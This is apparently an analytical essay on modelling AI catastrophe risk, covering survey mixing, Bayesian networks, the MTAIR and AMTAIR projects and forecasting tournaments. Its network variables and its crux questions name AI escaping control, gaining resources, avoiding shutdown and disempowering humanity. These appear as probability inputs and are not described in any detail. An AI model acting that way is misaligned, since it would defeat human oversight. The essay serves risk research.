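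The geometric mean of odds changes less, but this is poor evidence that dependence is weak. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a geometric mean of probabilities would be the same with or without mixing. The geometric mean of odds changes only because some products are large enough for odds and probabilities to differ noticeably. Bates's headline figure is therefore an average that is barely sensitive to the dependence the critics asked about.

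The comparison is approximate because some respondents skipped questions. The simulation draws each answer from the people who gave one, but nothing replaces a missing answer in a respondent's own product. If a spreadsheet ignores the blank when it multiplies, it in effect gives that step a probability of 100%, which makes the person's product too high and exaggerates the gap between the two rows.

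The respondents' direct answers also conflict with the products of their own answers for each step. When Bates asked for the overall probability of an out-of-control catastrophe, the geometric mean of odds was 23.2%, but the same average of the respondents' own products is 2.3%. Bates took the 23.2% as a sign of consistency because it is close to the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers. As with the superforecasters, the gap between the direct answers and the respondents' own products may come from incomplete conditioning or from catastrophes outside the listed steps, and mixing the answers cannot correct either problem.

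### The defence of independence

Bates published a table of the correlations between answers to the six questions. More of them were statistically significant than chance would produce. Most of the significant ones involved the alignment question, and positive correlations outnumbered negative ones.

Bates still thought independence was a reasonable assumption, because the correlations did not look large and Bates knew of no strong theoretical argument that any particular pair of steps must be closely linked. Bates had also tested a four-step model that merged some steps because some pairs might be inseparable, and the geometric mean barely changed.

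The four-step test is weak support because it still mixes answers across the remaining steps and uses the average least sensitive to mixing. The table of correlations is not very reassuring either. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, but six questions make 15 pairs, so much smaller correlations can add up.

Suppose each of the six answers averages 68%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, which would not have stood out in the table. (The six averages multiply to 9.9%, close to the survey's result.) Each pair's correlation then raises the average product by about 0.2 × (0.30 / 0.68)² = 3.9%, so the 15 pairs raise it by about 58%, before counting the smaller effects of three or more answers varying together.

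The very low answers show the clustering more directly. Bates counted 19 answers below 10%, from ten people. Five people gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If the 19 answers were scattered at random across the survey, about 0.3 people on average would have three or more, but three people did. Low answers affect a product most, and the simulation spreads them among forecasts that would otherwise be much higher.

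Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI were a detailed emulation of a human brain, the route to it might also make alignment easier, so a simulation would have to sample the two answers together. Bates experimented with ways to do this but concluded that the problem needed a better statistician. In reply to critics, Bates called correlation the strongest argument against the method and the essay's biggest limitation.

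### Aida and Bjorn

One of those critics used two imaginary forecasters to illustrate the problem. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 0.99⁶, or 94%. In the example, a reader trusts them equally.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own six answers | 47% | 0.4% |
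| Answers mixed independently | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The 47% is the average of the two overall estimates. Independent mixing gives each step an average probability of 54.5%, so the overall estimate is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Choosing Aida's or Bjorn's answer for each of the six steps gives 64 equally likely combinations. One uses only Aida's answers and another only Bjorn's, so the other 62 describe views that neither holds. A typical combination takes three answers from each and gives an overall probability of about 0.1%.

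Independent mixing also prevents the reader from learning which forecaster to trust, as in the earlier example of Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. If the first step comes true, the reader's trust in Bjorn should rise from 50% to 91%. Independent mixing uses 54.5% for all six steps, but the correct conditional probabilities are 54.5%, 91%, 98%, 99%, 99% and 99%, which multiply to 47%.

Bates preferred 0.4% as a summary because the average, 47%, would barely change if Aida's estimate were 1% instead of one in a million. That is reasonable if the reader thinks either Aida or Bjorn is right and gives each equal weight, because Bjorn's estimate then contributes 47 percentage points whatever Aida's is. The 0.4% summary makes more sense if the reader thinks each forecaster has part of the evidence and wants a compromise between them.

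The critic did not insist on 47% either. Bjorn could be right about some steps and wrong about others, so the critic suggested that a copula might represent their opinions as partly correlated. The example is extreme, but a milder version would explain why mixing lowered the survey's arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%.

### Shared causes or a general outlook

Whether to preserve the correlation between a person's answers depends on what causes it. Respondents may disagree about something that affects several steps, such as how quickly AI will improve or how well institutions will respond. They may also differ in temperament or in how willing they are to write down extreme numbers.

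Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 40% probability and a pessimist gives each 80%. If they disagree about a real common cause, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability that both steps happen is ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.8² = 40%. But if the true probability of each step is 60%, and temperament lowers one person's answers by 20 points and raises the other's by 20, the right figure is 0.6² = 36%. Averaging the two people's answers for each step before multiplying would give this figure.

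The gap grows with six steps and wider disagreement. The survey's 17.3% is the better estimate if people's differences reflect real uncertainty about a common cause, and 9.7% is better if these differences are personal errors that cancel out across respondents. Both are probably partly true, and how much each contributes cannot be determined from the correlations alone. Bates thought the positive correlations gave some support to a general factor of optimism. A survey could investigate this by also asking respondents about the suspected common cause and checking whether answers are still correlated among people who agree about it.

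A survey of single probabilities also leaves out the uncertainty within each person's answer. One respondent might give alignment a 50% chance of succeeding because the outcome seems like a coin toss. Another might give the same 50% because they think the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or hard, with a 1% chance. The simulation treats these two answers as identical. The spread of the synthetic forecasts therefore reflects how much people disagree, and it may be a poor guide to how different the possible worlds are.

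### Carlsmith's premises in Analytica

In 2023, members of the MTAIR project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams of connected quantities. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises, or select those of Carlsmith or his reviewers, and choose how much uncertainty to put around each number. The model represents that uncertainty with a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve.

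Carlsmith's figures give a risk of 5% when no uncertainty is attached to them. As the uncertainty around every premise increases, the median risk falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

The earlier example of six premises shows why. Suppose each premise has a probability of either 20% or 80%, chosen independently with equal chances. The average for each is 50%, so the mean of the product is 0.5⁶ = 1.6%, the same as if every probability were 50%. But the median case has three high values and three low ones, which gives a product of only 0.8³ × 0.2³ = 0.4%. The mean is higher than the median because a few cases have mostly high values.

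The mean in Analytica does decline slightly, because the developers held the median of each premise fixed as they widened its distribution. When a premise has a median above 50%, such as Carlsmith's last premise at 95%, values have more room to fall than to rise, so widening the distribution lowers its mean. When the developers held the means fixed instead, the decline disappeared.

They conclude that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion. The probability of catastrophe is the mean, so a lower median does not make the world safer. The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns whether the number of other civilisations is zero, and adding uncertainty changes the answer to that question. If there is an even chance of ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising.

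Listing conditions for survival reverses the illusion. Suppose humanity survives only if six conditions all hold, each with a probability of either 20% or 80% as before. The chance of survival is then their product, which has a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.4%. The median chance of catastrophe is therefore 99.6%, higher than the mean of 98.4%, so uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. This reversal requires a different claim from Carlsmith's, such as Soares's claim that many things must all go right. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negative statements would not produce it.

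The mean is stable because the model treats the premises as independent. It includes no covariance between them, although its developers say the true covariances are probably not zero. If a common cause put all six premises at 80% or 20% together, the mean would rise from 1.6% to 13%, as before, but a model without covariance cannot show this.

The omission also affects what the model implies about experts. One of its graphs, based on the spread of the reviewers' answers, shows a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and a 10% chance that they would put it above 15%. These experts are imaginary, and each one's six answers are unrelated. Carlsmith's actual reviewers tended to give high answers throughout or low answers throughout, so a simulation that kept each reviewer's answers together would produce more estimates at both extremes.

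One possible source of covariance came up at a workshop on the model. Participants found it hard to estimate the chance of $1 trillion of damage because many different worlds satisfied the earlier premises. In some, people had already deployed aligned AI for defence or had responded strongly to warning shots. In others, a misaligned system improved too fast for anyone to react. Participants had to average over all these worlds to estimate the chance of damage, and again to estimate the chance of disempowerment. Asking about the kind of world first, as with the easy and hard worlds earlier, would make both estimates easier.

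### Adding time to the model

Bates returned to the survey in a 2023 essay about a different simplification. In Carlsmith's model, alignment is either hard or not, regardless of when AGI arrives. But researchers may solve alignment given enough time, so the result also depends on whether they solve it before AGI arrives.

Bates built a model with three competing events: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, some other catastrophe, and a complete solution to alignment. Whichever comes first rules out the others. The model runs thousands of simulations, each drawing dates at random from the survey answers while keeping the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages.

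Including time cut the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always be solved too late. But respondents gave a wide range of dates, and about 20% expected alignment to be solved before the catastrophe. Some of the reduction comes from cases where another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, happens before AI can cause one.

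The new model accounts for how AGI's arrival date affects the time available for alignment research. In the simulations, AGI in 2070 carries about half the risk of AGI in 2024. Bates acknowledges that the model crudely assumes alignment is a single discovery that removes the danger completely, and that money or expertise might limit progress more than time does.

The model still mixes answers from different people, so the solution can arrive in time in some runs even if nobody predicted that it would. Suppose one respondent expects a catastrophe in 2040 and a solution in 2050, while another expects them in 2070 and 2080. Both think the solution will come ten years too late. If a simulation draws the two dates separately, a quarter of its runs pair the 2070 catastrophe with the 2050 solution, and the catastrophe is averted. Since about a fifth of the real respondents did expect the solution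 first, mixing cannot account for the whole reduction. Drawing both dates from the same person on each run would show how much of the reduction remains.

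## Bayesian networks: the MTAIR project and models with numbers

Mixing survey answers at random breaks the links between them. A chain of premises keeps those links only if people condition every answer on all the earlier ones. In a Bayesian network, the modeller has to write down the links as arrows and probability tables.

### How a network stores a joint distribution

A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it, and the arrows may not form a loop. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Jakob Meyer, gives the formula that turns the tables into a joint distribution:

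P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given its parents) × … × P(Xₙ given its parents)

This is the chain rule, except that the network conditions each variable only on its parents instead of on all the earlier variables. The simplification is correct only if the other earlier variables provide no further information once the parents are known, so every missing arrow is an independence assumption.

The toy case in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* forms a small network. There is a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and a 60% chance that people have a strong incentive to build it. Both variables are parents of a third, which is whether anyone builds AGI.

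| Feasible? | Strong incentive? | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |

The chance that someone builds AGI is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 16.8%. The essay's first version, which did not include incentive, gave 24%. The fall comes from the new inputs as well as the second parent, since the answer would still be 24% if the top two rows were 95% and 57.5%.

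An extra arrow can also change the answer even when the marginal probabilities of the parents stay the same. Suppose a strong incentive attracts investment that helps make AGI feasible, so that AGI has a 40% chance of being feasible with the incentive and a 15% chance without it. The overall chance of feasibility is still 30%, but the dependence raises the chance that someone builds AGI from 16.8% to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 21.9%.

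#### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three patterns of arrows make up every network. In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. If the feasibility of AGI affects the probability of catastrophe only by allowing someone to build AGI, then once we know that AGI exists, learning that it was feasible doesn't change that probability.

In a common cause, one parent has several children. The essay suggests that incentive might affect whether people deploy AGI as well as whether they build it. Suppose that people who have built AGI deploy it 90% of the time if the incentive is strong and 20% if it is not. The chance that they both build and deploy it is 0.162 × 0.9 + 0.006 × 0.2 = 14.7%. Using the average deployment rate of 62% would give 10.4%. That average is too low because people rarely build AGI without a strong incentive. Learning that AGI has been built raises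 the probability of a strong incentive from 60% to 96%.

In a common effect, several parents share a child, and learning about the child makes the parents dependent even if no arrow joins them. In the original toy network, the feasibility of AGI and the incentive to build it are independent. If the deadline passes without AGI, the probability that it was feasible falls from 30% to 16%. If forecasters then learn that the incentive was weak, the probability rises to 29%, because the weak incentive explains why nobody built it. If they instead learn that the incentive was strong, the probability falls to 4%.

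#### The size of the tables

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2^k probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. Three parents require 8 probabilities, and ten require 1,024. This gives modellers a practical reason to leave out arrows, even between variables that probably affect each other.

A Bayesian network can require far fewer numbers than a full joint distribution. Listing the full joint distribution of n yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For the eleven variables in the essay's main network, that would be 2,047 numbers, but the network needs 73.

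### From a diagram of disagreements to the MTAIR map

The MTAIR project grew out of a diagram without numbers in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). The diagram connected the important disputed hypotheses about AI alignment to one another and to proposed solutions. Its purpose was to help researchers find out where they disagreed.

For that reason, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* leaves out premises that people in AI safety rarely dispute, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Omitting them is sensible in a map of disagreements but would be a weakness in a probability model. A premise that everyone takes for granted can be a common cause of many hypotheses, and if it turned out to be false, the probabilities of those hypotheses would all change together.

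Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led a team that extended the diagram. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) collects the results in eight posts. The team drew the extended diagram in Analytica and divided it into modules, each with its own smaller diagram.

Some modules cover inputs such as progress in hardware and neuroscience. These feed a module on the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team considers a precursor to and likely cause of transformative AI. Other modules cover how quickly capabilities might grow, whether trained systems might develop objectives of their own, and how much safety research could help. The final modules describe failures, including one in which a misaligned system or coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and another in which people gradually lose control.

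The map shows some of its logic with small AND, OR and NOT nodes, which are ordinary variables whose tables contain only 0% and 100%. For example, it includes two ways to prevent misaligned HLMI, which are aligning it in advance and correcting its course as it develops. If either is enough, an OR node combines them, with 100% in the three rows of its table where at least one method works and 0% in the row where neither does. An OR node does not assume that the two methods are independent. If both depend on how well people understand AI systems, arrows elsewhere in the map can show that.

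#### Arrows that inform

An arrow in the MTAIR map means that one question is relevant to another, not necessarily that the first causes the second. The module on analogies shows why the team chose this meaning. It includes arguments from human evolution, which do not cause progress in AI but may help people predict it.

That module feeds into the debates about both when HLMI will arrive and how fast it will then improve. Someone who thinks evolution produced human intelligence through a few small changes might expect HLMI to arrive early and improve fast. Suppose this view has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of early arrival is 70% and the chance of fast improvement is 60%; if it is wrong, the chances are 30% and 20%. The chance of both is then 24%, while multiplying their marginal probabilities of 50% and 40% gives 20%. The speed of improvement in turn affects the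 chance of catastrophe, so one view about evolution affects the final modules through more than one path.

In another, longer path on the map, whether HLMI behaves like an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both affect the chance of very rapid improvement, which affects the chance of catastrophe. People dispute each of these steps, and the map shows which later questions a given dispute affects.

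#### How much the project quantified

The 2021 map was qualitative and gave no overall probability of catastrophe. The team planned a second phase in which experts would supply numbers, but Englander wrote in a forum comment that they had not yet done much of the quantitative part or begun formal elicitation. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes an initial software implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates". Its abstract gives no estimate of the risk. Project members put numbers into their later Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument, but that model covers six premises rather than the whole map.

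Meyer's thesis describes a more complete project, with structured expert interviews, sensitivity analysis, and an estimated 200 to 400 hours of expert work for each model. Englander's comment is better evidence of what the team had done by then, because Englander was one of the team's leaders.

The team planned to ask experts about both the map's structure and the probabilities. Users would be able to replace either with their own views, and a simulation could use the answers of selected experts or a weighted average. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight posts, asked readers for advice on how to proceed.

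Averaging each table entry across experts before running the network would lose the links between each expert's answers, as mixing did in the survey simulations. Running each expert's network separately and then averaging the results preserves those links.

Averaging the results of whole networks also works when experts disagree about arrows. In the toy case, suppose one expert thinks incentive affects feasibility and another thinks it does not. Their networks give 21.9% and 16.8%, so a reader who trusts them equally should use about 19%.

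### A network with numbers

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* then presents a complete numerical network, posted in 2022 as "AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants". Its structure comes from criminal cases, in which a suspect needs means, motive and opportunity. An AI system also has to exist, so the network includes whether people can build AGI and whether they want to.

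| Variable | Parents | Central probability for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable design for AGI | None | 65% |
| Building AGI is affordable | None | 65% |
| Users cannot see the AGI's dangerous features | None | 50% |
| Users understand the surrounding system poorly | None | 40% |
| The surrounding system gives the AGI enough levers to cause a catastrophe | None | 20% |
| Misaligned goals (motive) | Design, poor understanding | With a viable design: 80% if understanding is poor, 60% if not |
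| Escape from control (opportunity) | Design, poor understanding | Same as for misaligned goals |
| Enough power (means) | Design, levers | About 100% if both hold |
| Incentive to build and deploy | Goals, escape, power, unseen dangers | 1% to 80% |
| Someone builds AGI | Design, affordability, incentive | With a viable, affordable design: 95% with incentive, 50% without |
| Catastrophe | Goals, escape, power, AGI built, incentive | If the first four hold: 95% with incentive, 10% without |

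Where the table states a condition, the probability is zero unless that condition holds. This rule determines 43 of the 73 probabilities, leaving 30 to estimate. The two 65% figures draw on Carlsmith and on a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Carlsmith is also the source for the 80% incentive figure and the 95% chance of catastrophe. Many of the other estimates are the essay's own placeholders, including most of the lower incentive figures, which it calls speculative. The essay claims expertise in modelling inference problems but not in AI.

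The essay gives a range for almost every number and runs the network 10,000 times for each year. The ranges below are one standard deviation either side.

| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same, if someone has built AGI | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

Between 2070 and 2100, the chance of AGI less than doubles, but the chance of catastrophe almost quadruples. This is because the date acts as a common cause, raising all five starting probabilities, and catastrophe needs several of the conditions at once. But the network treats each year separately, so events in one year do not affect the next. According to the essay, the figures conditional on AGI also do not account for how long AGI has existed.

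According to a footnote in the essay, another analysis, apparently Bates's, reached a very similar estimate by a different method. But Bates asked respondents to assume that someone invents AGI, so the figure comparable to Bates's 1.6% is 5.32%, not 1.68%.

#### Separating dependence from the inputs

The essay does not test how much dependence matters. Comparing its 1.68% with Carlsmith's 5% cannot show this either, because the two models use different variables and numbers. A fair test would remove only the links between the final variable's parents, and keep the marginal probabilities and the final variable's conditional probability table the same.

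Using only the central values for 2070, the network gives 1.58%, close to the published 1.68%. The marginal probabilities are 44% for misaligned goals, 44% for escape, 13% for enough power, 32% for someone building AGI and 66% for incentive. Putting these into the final table as if they were independent gives 0.54%. Dependence therefore raises the estimate by a factor of about 2.9 overall, although some links lower it.

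| Link | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Four necessary conditions all need a viable design | × 3.64 |
| Poor understanding makes both misaligned goals and escape more likely | × 1.02 |
| Visible danger reduces the incentive, so people are less likely to build AGI | × 0.90 |
| The weaker incentive also makes catastrophe less likely once AGI exists | × 0.88 |

Most of the difference comes from the design variable. Misaligned goals, escape, power and the existence of AGI all require a viable design, so the independent calculation multiplies by that 65% four times instead of once. This mistake is easy to avoid in a short chain, but harder to notice when someone takes the four marginal probabilities from different reports.

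A chain with correct conditional probabilities gives exactly the same answer as the network:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.68 × 0.69 × 0.68 × 0.58 ≈ 1.6%

The factors are viable design, affordability, levers, misaligned goals, escape, someone building AGI and catastrophe, each conditional on the earlier ones. With a network, nobody has to guess numbers like the final 58%, which is an average over cases with and without incentive, given that the six earlier conditions hold. The network calculates such numbers from the answers to narrower questions, though this does not inherently make it more accurate than a chain for the one question considered here.

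Experience with another model supports the use of narrow questions. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method for modelling cyber risk in which experts estimate how indicators of AI capability affect separate risk factors, which are then combined. Jakub Krys, who worked on the model, reports that this detailed approach suits expert elicitation better than asking for the total risk. But Krys treats the reliability of combining the individual estimates into a final figure as a separate question. Better answers to the narrow questions help less if the model connects them wrongly.

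#### Asking the network other questions

The same tables also show how the risk would change if someone learned the value of one of the starting variables.

| Starting variable | Risk by 2070 if true | Risk by 2070 if false |
|---|---|---|
| Viable design | 2.4% | 0% |
| Building AGI is affordable | 2.4% | 0% |
| The surrounding system provides enough levers | 7.9% | 0% |
| Users cannot see dangerous features | 2.9% | 0.2% |
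| Users understand the surrounding system poorly | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Two of these variables describe what users know, but their effects on the risk differ greatly. The risk is more than twelve times as high when users cannot see an AGI's dangerous features as when they can. Poor understanding of the surrounding system less than doubles it. Carlsmith's chain does not allow this comparison because it has no separate variable for either.

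The large effect of visibility depends heavily on one guess. The incentive table gives only a 1% chance that people will want an AGI if they know that it has misaligned goals and can escape control. Competition might make them want it anyway. Raising the chance from 1% to 30% increases the overall risk only from 1.6% to 2.1%, but unseen dangers then multiply the risk by 2.4 instead of 12. A guess that barely changes the overall risk can therefore change whether research on making AI understandable looks like a priority.

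#### What the missing arrows leave out

The network has arrows between 18 of its 55 pairs of variables. No arrows connect the five starting variables, so the network treats them as independent, but the essay's own explanations suggest that they aren't. It says that warning shots could lead people to separate their systems, which would leave an AGI fewer levers, and could help users recognise misuse. It also mentions testing tools that might reveal both an AI's dangerous features and weaknesses in the system around it.

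A general level of alertness could represent these shared influences. Suppose the world is equally likely to be alert or complacent:

| | Alert world | Complacent world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot see dangerous features | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Users understand the surrounding system poorly | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Enough levers for a catastrophe | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2070 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

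The averages for the three starting variables match the original network, but the risk is 2.0% instead of 1.6%.

The link between design and affordability may matter more. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that it would become possible and affordable to build APS systems, which already seems to require a viable design. The essay gives design and affordability 65% each and treats them as independent, so both hold 42% of the time. If they always came true together, the original model would give a risk of 2.4%. Adding the alertness variable would raise this to 3.1%, about twice the model's original figure, without changing the marginal probability of any starting variable.

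Uncertainty about the parameters adds a smaller dependence between factors. The essay describes no correlation between its random draws, but the two 65% figures may come from related evidence. Using the same draw for both would raise the average risk by about 5%.

### Extracting networks with language models

Building a network by hand takes a long time. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed up the work with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract networks from written arguments. Meyer developed it for a master's thesis in philosophy and economics.

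As the implementation chapter, *AMTAIR*, explains, the system works in stages:

1. A language model reads the text and lists the variables and the causes of each one.
2. The system turns that list into questions about marginal and conditional probabilities.
3. A language model answers them, using numbers in the text where it can and inferring the rest.
4. Ordinary software builds the network, calculates with it and draws an interactive diagram.

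People can check the arrows before the system collects probabilities. Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude, so the results apply to language models available by May 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Meyer proposes filling in probabilities that the text does not supply with the maximum entropy principle, which chooses the least informative values consistent with what is known. These estimates can omit dependence between variables, although Meyer calls them conservative. If a variable's table contains 50% in every row, its parents have no effect on it, even though the diagram shows arrows from them. If a modeller knows only the marginal probabilities, maximum entropy makes the variables independent, which understates the risk in a conjunctive model with a shared cause of danger.

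#### The test on Carlsmith's report

Meyer first tried a standard teaching example in which rain and a sprinkler can each wet the grass, and people seldom run the sprinkler when it rains. Seven probabilities determine this network, but AMTAIR generates 18 questions. Some of the extra questions are about marginal probabilities that already follow from the tables, so the answers can contradict one another. In the printed output, the probabilities given for wet grass (32%) and the sprinkler (45%) are the reverse of what its tables imply.

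The network extracted from Carlsmith's report is much larger, with 23 variables, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions. It is also sparse. It has only seven more arrows than the minimum needed to connect all its variables, and 224 of the 253 pairs of variables have no direct link.

Meyer concludes that the extraction captured both the structure of Carlsmith's argument and his estimate of the risk. A published excerpt casts doubt on whether it captured the estimate. The excerpt includes a 5% probability of catastrophe, but it also includes a 20.8% probability of human disempowerment, and a probability of catastrophe that is 95% if disempowerment happens and zero otherwise. Those numbers imply a 19.8% probability of catastrophe, about four times the stated figure.

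The error probably arose because the figure for disempowerment leaves out Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failures and his 40% for disempowerment given those failures. His first three premises alone multiply to exactly 20.8% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40). Including the other two would reduce the figure to 5.4%, and the probability of catastrophe to about 5%. Checking each marginal probability against the tables would have exposed the problem without expertise in AI.

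#### Error rates

*Appendix M* of the thesis compares AMTAIR's extractions with people's. On well-structured arguments, AMTAIR's structural F1 score was about 0.75 to 0.80. An F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. If both shares were 80% for a network with 29 arrows, the system would find about 23 of them, miss about six and add about six incorrect ones. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers.

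AMTAIR's probabilities fell within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases. That margin is wide for a model that multiplies probabilities. Carlsmith's probabilities for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment could each be 15 points lower and still count as accurate, but his overall estimate would fall from 5% to 1.5%. If each were 15 points higher, which would also count as accurate, the estimate would rise to 12%.

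These error rates are provisional. The appendix lists a benchmark of more than 100 arguments as future work, and the main chapter describes comprehensive validation as still to come and predicts what it "would likely reveal". Without knowing how many texts the reported scores are based on, readers cannot easily judge how well they would apply to other arguments.

People also disagree about the right network. Meyer asked two people to map the same 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, which describes how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while Meyer says AMTAIR takes under two minutes. According to *Appendix N*, the two people found the same main pathways, but their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. *Appendix M* gives an overlap of about 85% on the main causal relationships and a correlation of about 0.6 between their probability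 estimates.

In their map, AI-compromised political decision-making feeds into the risks of nuclear conflict, pandemics and climate catastrophe, so an error in its probability carries over to all three.

#### The links that extraction misses

*Appendix L* describes some of the problems Meyer had writing instructions for the language models. With an early version, the models invented variables to make an argument look complete and confused causes with logical support. Treating "likely" as 70% everywhere gave nonsensical results because authors use the word differently. When the models estimated probabilities one at a time, the answers often broke the rules of probability. Small changes to the instructions could still alter the output greatly.

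Links that a text only implies are especially hard to extract. *Discussion* gives the example of a sentence stating that current methods might achieve alignment, but economic incentives favour capabilities over safety and make technical solutions look insufficient. AMTAIR might extract the claims about alignment and incentives without connecting them. The omission matters because those incentives could be a common cause of weak safety work and hasty deployment. Authors often leave shared background conditions unstated, so such errors may remove common causes more often than other links.

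Meyer suggests several remedies: adding hidden common causes, using copulas, calculating the range of results under different correlations, and comparing networks with different arrows. Meyer would start with independence and add correlations where a sensitivity analysis shows that they matter. That analysis has to include new arrows, because changing the probabilities in an existing network shows which tables matter but not the effect of a missing link. In the eleven-variable network, for example, changing any single starting probability would not have revealed the effect of shared alertness.

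### Evidence and intervention

Networks can also help compare policies, but only if their arrows represent causes. Meyer gives a hypothetical example in which developers must certify that an AI system is safe before deploying it. In the example, this requirement lowers the chance that they deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the existential risk from about 5% to 1.2%. The assumed effectiveness comes from a comparison with regulation in other fields, so the example illustrates the method and is not evidence that certification would work this well.

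A law that stops deployment affects the calculation differently from a developer's own decision not to deploy. In the network extracted from Carlsmith's report, when incentives to deploy are strong, the chance of deployment is 90% if the AI is deceptive and 75% if it is not. When incentives are weak, those chances are 60% and 30%. Suppose incentives have an 80% chance of being strong, and the AI independently has a 50% chance of being deceptive. If a developer chooses to withhold a system, the probability that incentives are strong falls from 80% to 56%, because weak incentives would help explain that choice. The probability stays at 80% if a law forces the developer to withhold the system.

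A modeller who confuses the two cases will conclude that the law has also weakened the incentives, and so underestimate the pressure to evade it. The arrows in the MTAIR map show which information bears on which question. That is enough for updating on a developer's choice, but predicting the effect of a law also requires judging which arrows are causal.

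## Forecasting tournaments: conditional questions, trees and scenarios

In most of the networks and chains described so far, the modeller chose the conditional probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use predictions, has instead asked forecasters for them. It asks how likely an AI catastrophe is if a particular event happens by 2030, and the answers show which events the forecasters think the risk depends on.

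### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI and other threats. They had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction due to AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

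FRI's researchers chose the questions, most of which were about one event at a time. The answers can therefore show whether people who expect fast progress also expect more risk, but this correlation doesn't show how forecasters think the date of a breakthrough would change the chance of extinction. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction.

The tournament's definition of extinction "due to AI" may create a different kind of dependence, in which risks overlap. The definition includes extinctions that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could therefore count toward both the risk from AI and the risk from pathogens, so adding the two risks could count some extinctions twice.

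### The search for cruxes

After the tournament, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. In April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

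The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The question defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than Carlsmith's outcome, because AI could permanently disempower humanity without causing extinction or such a collapse.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that could happen by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe after a "no" from those answers. With C for the crux and U for the catastrophe:

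P(U given not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The table shows each group's median answers for some of the cruxes.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
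| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
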